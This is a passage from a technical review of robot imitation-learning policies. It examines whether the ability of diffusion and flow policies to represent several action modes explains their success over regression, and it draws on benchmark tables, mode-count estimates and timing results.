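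CTP took 0.95 milliseconds per chunk, while a diffusion policy with 100 passes took 903. Fewer passes account for a factor of 100 in the speed-up. The remaining factor of about 9.5 must come from the network or the software, since each diffusion pass took about 9 milliseconds even though the diffusion policy has slightly fewer parameters.

Cutting the number of flow steps saves proportionally less time in large robot models that also process images and written instructions, because that processing runs once per chunk regardless of the number of steps. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) timed six such models on one type of graphics processor in *When One Step Is Enough*. Using one flow step instead of the usual four to ten made the models 1.6 to 4.8 times faster. For π0.5, a widely used model with 3.3 billion parameters, the time fell from 80 to 50 milliseconds. One-step generation also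 made the robots' movements less diverse, as the theory of flow policies predicts.

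## Does keeping the modes make robots succeed more often?

A policy that averages two modes can fail every time, as the regression policy did in the tissue-grasping trials. Many researchers have therefore credited the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to represent several modes. Pan and colleagues trace this belief to two 2023 papers, *Diffusion Policy* by Chi and colleagues and another by Moritz Reuss and colleagues. Shafiullah and colleagues had made a similar argument for BeT in 2022.

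A policy that keeps the modes might succeed more often because it can take several routes, or only because it doesn't average the routes and steer between them. A policy that always goes left also avoids this averaging, so evidence that being able to take several routes doesn't help wouldn't show that averaging is harmless.

### Regression and flow with the same network

In many earlier comparisons, the diffusion or flow policy also had a more advanced network than the regression policy. Pan and colleagues removed this difference by training both kinds of policy with the same three networks. They used 28 benchmarks, with inputs ranging from object positions to camera images and written instructions. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mainly those requiring high precision.

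The table shows the success rates of the best checkpoints for one of the networks, a diffusion transformer, except for Push-T, where the figures are task scores. In Tool-Hang, the arm has to position parts very precisely.

| Task | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 98% | 92% |
| Kitchen, last stage | 98% | 98% |
| Square, one operator | 100% | 94% |
| Square, six operators | 88% | 72% |
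| Transport, one operator | 80% | 50% |
| Transport, six operators | 40% | 12% |
| Tool-Hang | 86% | 52% |

If regression's main problem were that it averages modes, flow's lead over regression should grow when the demonstrations come from six operators with different habits. The lead grew from 6 to 16 points on Square but stayed at about 30 on Transport. With a second network, it stayed at 4 points on Square and fell from 20 to 16 on Transport. Measured as a ratio, however, flow's lead on Transport was larger with six operators for both networks, so this comparison is inconclusive.

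The choice of network often mattered more than the choice between regression and flow. On Tool-Hang, regression's best success rate ranged from 31% to 73% across the three networks.

### Do the trained policies have several modes?

Pan and colleagues then checked whether their flow policies had learned more than one mode. They picked scenes where a choice seemed likely: Push-T with the robot on the T's axis of symmetry, Kitchen at the start of a run, and Tool-Hang just before the insertion, where the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. They sampled many action chunks from each scene, using different starting noise. The chunks formed a single cluster in every scene, and in Push-T all the paths went round the same side.

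They also replaced the sampled action chunk with the mean of 64 samples. If the samples had included both left and right turns, the mean would have been a path between them.

| Task | Random noise | Mean of 64 samples | Noise fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Push-T (score) | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 97% | 99% |

Executing the mean cost at most four points. These policies can't owe their success to using several modes, because they hardly had any.

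However, both results describe the trained policies, and a policy that lost a mode in training would give the same results. For example, the Push-T policies of Zhang and colleagues nearly always rotated the block one way, although the demonstrations contained both directions equally often. These policies would have looked single-mode in both tests. Clusters and mean actions therefore can't show that the demonstrations had only one mode, or that regression did not suffer from averaging.

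Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives more direct evidence on whether having several routes helps. On the simulated two-mode tasks, it restored much of the rarer mode but did not change success much. All the routes were open in those tasks, so having a spare one could not help.

### A demonstrator that never varies

To remove the modes from the data, Pan and colleagues recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always acted the same way in the same situation. When trained on the original human demonstrations, flow succeeded in 78% of rollouts and regression in 58%. When trained on the new ones, flow succeeded in 72% and regression in 64%.

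Flow still had an advantage, so modes can't be the whole explanation. But its lead shrank from 20 points to 8, so human inconsistency could explain more than half of the original gap. That inconsistency may include separate modes, as well as pauses and corrections.

In a further experiment with smaller networks, Pan and colleagues deliberately varied the demonstrations of a trained policy by inserting random delays and, in one dataset, random noise as well. The table shows the best results, averaged over the three networks.

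| Source of the Tool-Hang demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 77% | 52% | 25 points |
| Deterministic policy | 70% | 53% | 17 points |
| Policy with random delays | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Policy with random delays and noise | 63% | 50% | 13 points |

The delays make both waiting and moving possible actions for the same observation, yet flow's lead was smaller with the delays than without them. This is a mild test because the average of waiting and moving is a slower movement, which usually still works, unlike the average of two routes around an obstacle.

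### A two-step policy without a random choice

Pan and colleagues attribute flow's remaining advantage to the way it computes an action. A flow policy refines its prediction over several steps, each step has its own training target, and training adds noise to the intermediate actions. To test this, they built the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which has these features but returns a single action for each observation. Its loss is

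L = |π(s, 0, 0) − a|² + |π(s, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a|²

where the network π receives the observation s, a rough action and a number that marks the step, a is the demonstrated action and z is random noise. At deployment, the policy predicts an action from the observation alone, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back into the network for one correction.

On Tool-Hang, MIP succeeded in 80% of rollouts, about the same as flow. Using one step instead of two lowered success to 54%, as did training without noise. Removing the training target for the first step lowered it to 42%.

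MIP and flow predicted held-out demonstrations no more accurately than regression did. But when Pan and colleagues pushed the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, MIP and flow produced actions closer to the space spanned by demonstrated actions from nearby states. They call this property manifold adherence, and they don't know why repeated computation increases it. Manifold adherence doesn't test for mode averaging, because the midpoint of two demonstrated actions lies in the space they span.

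MIP matches flow on these benchmarks without offering several modes, but it may not be safe when the demonstrated actions really do have several modes. In the steering example, its first step returns the mean, 0. If that output is off by as little as 0.02, an ideal second step moves it to 0.92, close to a normal right turn. But a real network learns the second step only from slightly noisy versions of demonstrated actions. It is therefore trained without examples near 0 and may leave the action there.

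How often a policy replans can determine whether averaging across modes makes it fail. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) tested MIP and ordinary squared-error regression on D3IL's obstacle task. Both failed in every rollout when they executed ten actions before replanning, but succeeded in every rollout when they replanned after every two. BeT succeeded in 81% of rollouts with the ten-action interval.

### How many modes do the datasets contain?

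Datres and colleagues examined the demonstrations directly, which avoids the problem of policies that have lost modes. Their estimator works in four steps:

1. Pick a recorded state and find similar states in other demonstrations, at most one from each.
2. Take the action chunk that followed each of these states and compress it to two numbers.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the states and compressed chunks together, then calculate which chunks it predicts for the chosen state.
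4. Draw 4,096 samples from this prediction, move each one uphill to the nearest peak in probability, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

The mixture has to include the states because nearby states often need slightly different actions, which the method could otherwise count as modes. On the four navigation tasks, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92, almost exactly the true numbers. The table shows the averages over 1,000 states from each robot dataset.

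| Dataset | Modes, chunks of 10 actions | Modes, chunks of 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Block pushing, UR3 arm | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated arm tasks with written instructions. Researchers have used most of these simulated datasets to show that a policy can handle several modes, but nearly all the states in them seem to have only one mode.

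Even when states average close to one mode, a few ambiguous moments can decide whether a run succeeds. If every ambiguous Push-T state has two modes, an average of 1.07 means that about 7% of the states are ambiguous. In a demonstration with 125 recorded moments, eight or nine would be ambiguous, and a policy that steers into an obstacle during any of them may fail the whole run. Datres and colleagues note that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start and at forks.

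Push-T has such uneven choices. According to *PRISM* (2026), most demonstrations push in the same direction when the robot starts near a corner of the T's top edge, but they split between left and right when it starts near the centre.

The estimate also depends on how similar two states must be to count as neighbours. For Kitchen with chunks of 30 actions, it is 1.00 with a strict limit, 1.23 with the standard one and 1.15 with a loose one. A strict limit leaves few neighbours to compare, so a value of exactly 1 may reflect a lack of data. The estimator can also overcount, as it does in the tissue-grasping task, where it gives 2.27 although there are only two sides to choose from.

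A cruder measure gives broadly similar results for arm tasks. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts a dataset's states and actions into ten clusters each, then checks how often states from the same cluster share an action cluster. Actions were more uniform in picking and pushing with an arm than in walking or rotating an object in a robotic hand. With only ten clusters, quite different states are grouped together, so some of the variety in actions may come from differences between states rather than a real choice between actions.

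### Success rates on the same datasets

Datres and colleagues' results don't follow the pattern expected if the number of modes determined which policy works best. Regression would then do well on LIBERO and Meta-World and worse on Kitchen and block pushing. The table shows each policy's best checkpoint, except on LIBERO and Meta-World, where the researchers tested only the last one.

| Benchmark | Regression | Flow | Best policy with a latent |
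|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 93.6% | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Meta-World | 57.7% | 34.1% | 73.5% |
| Push-T, object positions (score out of 1) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Push-T, camera images (score out of 1) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Block pushing, UR3 arm (out of 2) | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.96 |
| Kitchen, object positions (out of 4) | 2.78 | 2.83 | 3.26 |
| Kitchen, camera images (out of 4) | 1.86 | 2.58 | 2.67 |

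Regression was best at block pushing, which has more modes per state than most of these datasets. On Meta-World, where the data is nearly single-mode, the best latent policy led regression by 16 points and flow trailed it by 24. The last column has an advantage because it takes the best of five designs for each row. Even so, the 24-point deficit must come from something other than modes, such as the network or the training settings.

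### When modes do decide the outcome

Yang varied the modes and kept the rest of the task the same. A simulated point had to pass an obstacle, and each dataset contained 400 demonstrations. Yang compared five policies that sample their actions with a regression policy trained on absolute error.

| Demonstrations | Lead of the sampling policies |
|---|---|
| One route | −3 points |
| Two routes | +72 points |
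| Two routes whose average is also valid | −4 points |
| Two routes, very small hint in the starting position | +13 points |
| Two routes, larger hint in the starting position | −6 points |

With two routes to choose from, policies that kept both modes succeeded far more often than regression policies, although with five training runs the uncertainty interval for the difference extends from 32 to 93 points. The lead almost vanished when the average of the two routes was itself a valid path or when the starting position hinted at which route to take. Even a slight hint lets a regression policy learn to go left from some starts and right from others.

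This may be why modes have so little effect on the standard benchmarks. Their demonstrations start from varied positions, and detailed observations nearly always differ a little between demonstrations that went left and those that went right. Pan and colleagues found that regression and flow completed the Kitchen tasks in similarly varied orders, which fits this explanation.

Yang also tried to predict the sampling policies' lead on other tasks from the measured number of modes, but the predictions failed on all six robomimic datasets and on two D3IL tasks. The number of modes is not enough to predict whether a regression policy will fail, because failure also depends on whether the average action is valid and whether the robot can recover by replanning.

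### Committing to one mode

Yang's own policy, ElevateHead, sorts whole demonstrations into up to 32 groups. At the first point where the demonstrations split, it picks a group at random and keeps it as an extra input for the rest of the run. On Kitchen, it completed all four household tasks in 45.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for BeT. The same networks completed all four in 24.8% of runs when they acted without a chosen group, so committing to a group seems to have helped a lot.

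However, when Yang forced the policy to use a single group, the success rate ranged from 7% to 84%, depending on the group. Always using the best group would have nearly doubled the policy's success rate. The 84% is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many results, but it shows that keeping every mode in its demonstrated proportion can make a policy succeed much less often than using only the best one.

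These results are weak evidence about diffusion and flow policies. Yang's diffusion policy never completed all four tasks, and the flow policy did so in 11% of runs. But a published diffusion policy with different training and action settings succeeded in all 50 of its test runs on the same software.

### What happens when a route is blocked?

To test whether keeping a spare mode helps, Yang blocked a demonstrated route with a wall that never appeared in training. The deterministic policies failed in every run, while the sampling policies succeeded in 42% of runs on average.

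This comparison overstates the benefit of spare modes. Regression had succeeded in at most 28% of runs with both routes open, so the wall didn't cause most of its failures. A fairer baseline would be a policy that has dropped one mode and reliably follows the other. If the wall is equally likely to be on either side and the policy can't detect it, a policy that always goes left succeeds half the time, as does one that picks a side at random.

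The sampling policies' 33–48% is close to what such luck would give. Yang concludes that a policy must reconsider its choice to recover. ElevateHead never reconsiders, and it did no better than the others. A test on a real arm with one side blocked is planned.

*Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* (2024) introduced Deep Diffusion Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning method, and used it to teach a simulated four-legged robot several routes through a maze. The method estimates future reward separately for each route, and a planner can request any of the routes with a code. When new obstacles were added and the robot stayed in one place for ten steps, the planner requested a different route. This robot reached the goal considerably more often than robots that had learned only one route, which tended to stay stuck in front of the obstacle.

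Varied behaviour also helped during learning. In a maze with two goals, the method that kept several modes found both and collected more total reward. Most of the other methods converged on the easier goal, which gave a smaller reward. The method that kept several modes did not consistently learn faster, and its training took about five times as long as that of two standard methods.

Peng and colleagues handle a changed workspace by recalculating the possible routes from the robot's current local map. Their policy learns from demonstrations which route to choose and how to follow it. It succeeded in over 95% of simulated runs in both familiar and new test cases. Four policies trained on the same kind of recorded data reached at most 43% in familiar cases and 20% in new ones. A hand-written rule that chose among the same candidate routes succeeded in 79% and 67%. Much of the benefit therefore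 came from having valid routes for the current scene, and the rest came from learning to choose among them.

### Randomness only at decision points

If real choices are rare, a policy could be random at the forks and deterministic everywhere else. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, build a flow policy on this idea. Its starting point for each chunk is a blend:

start = (1 − w) × recent actions + w × random noise

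A small network sets a weight w between 0 and 1 for each action dimension. With w near 0, the flow starts from the robot's recent actions, which are usually close to the next ones, so there is little left to learn. With w near 1, it starts from noise, like an ordinary flow policy.

Without an extra loss to prevent it, training would push w towards 0 everywhere because recent actions make the prediction easier. For each training example, this loss uses the 20 examples with the most similar recent actions and measures how much their next actions differ. If the starting points are less spread out than these next actions, the loss increases w. These examples don't have to come from similar scenes, so w can also rise where the camera image already determines the next action. That adds unneeded noise but doesn't remove a mode.

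The policy also cuts its flow steps from ten to as few as one when w is small. On real robots it took about 5 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 28 for an ordinary flow policy and 3 for a deterministic one. Over four real tasks with two modes each, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than the ordinary flow policy's, and it used both modes at least as evenly on three of the tasks. Each task had only 10 or 20 rollouts per policy, so the difference in balance could easily be due to chance.

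One of these tasks was picking up a cup by the rim or the handle. The ordinary flow policy drifted towards a single mode when it trained on fewer demonstrations or for too long. MARS kept a split equivalent to 6–4 in both cases.

MARS's higher success rate doesn't seem to come mainly from keeping the modes, since it also did best on a simulated cube-stacking task with only one strategy. After 100 epochs, MARS succeeded in 98% of rollouts, the deterministic policy in 86% and the ordinary flow policy in 58%. The flow policy was still improving, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Jia, An and colleagues suggest that a little randomness absorbs small differences between demonstrations, while too much makes the task harder to learn.

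### Large robot models

There is less evidence on large models. Pan and colleagues took π0, a pre-trained vision-language-action model that turns images and instructions into actions, and fine-tuned it on LIBERO with different outputs. The table gives success rates on four groups of tasks.

| Output | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 78.0% |
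| Regression, absolute error | 95.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% | 62.4% |
| Flow, ten steps | 97.4% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 81.6% |
| MIP, two steps | 95.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 82.2% |

Regression with squared error averaged a 90.6% success rate, flow 92.5% and MIP 92.7%. For this model and benchmark, being able to sample several modes brought little or no benefit. That fits the estimate of barely more than one mode per state in LIBERO, where the instruction usually determines what the robot should do.

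The experiment covers only fine-tuning. The regression versions started from π0's network, which had already been trained as a flow model on a large collection of robot data. The experiment did not test whether regression would work as well for that original training, and Pan and colleagues describe generative policies as uniquely suited to pre-training on many tasks.

Large real-robot datasets could also contain more modes than the simulated ones. Pan and colleagues think modes are hard to find in the benchmarks because the demonstrations are sparse. When there are only a few hundred demonstrations and each observation contains many numbers, the dataset rarely includes two people acting differently at nearly the same observation. If so, recording the same scene thousands of times with many operators would produce more conflicting actions, and regression might average them. Datres and colleagues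 leave counting the modes in such datasets to future work. Their estimator would need changes first, because it compares measured positions and many large datasets rely on camera images.
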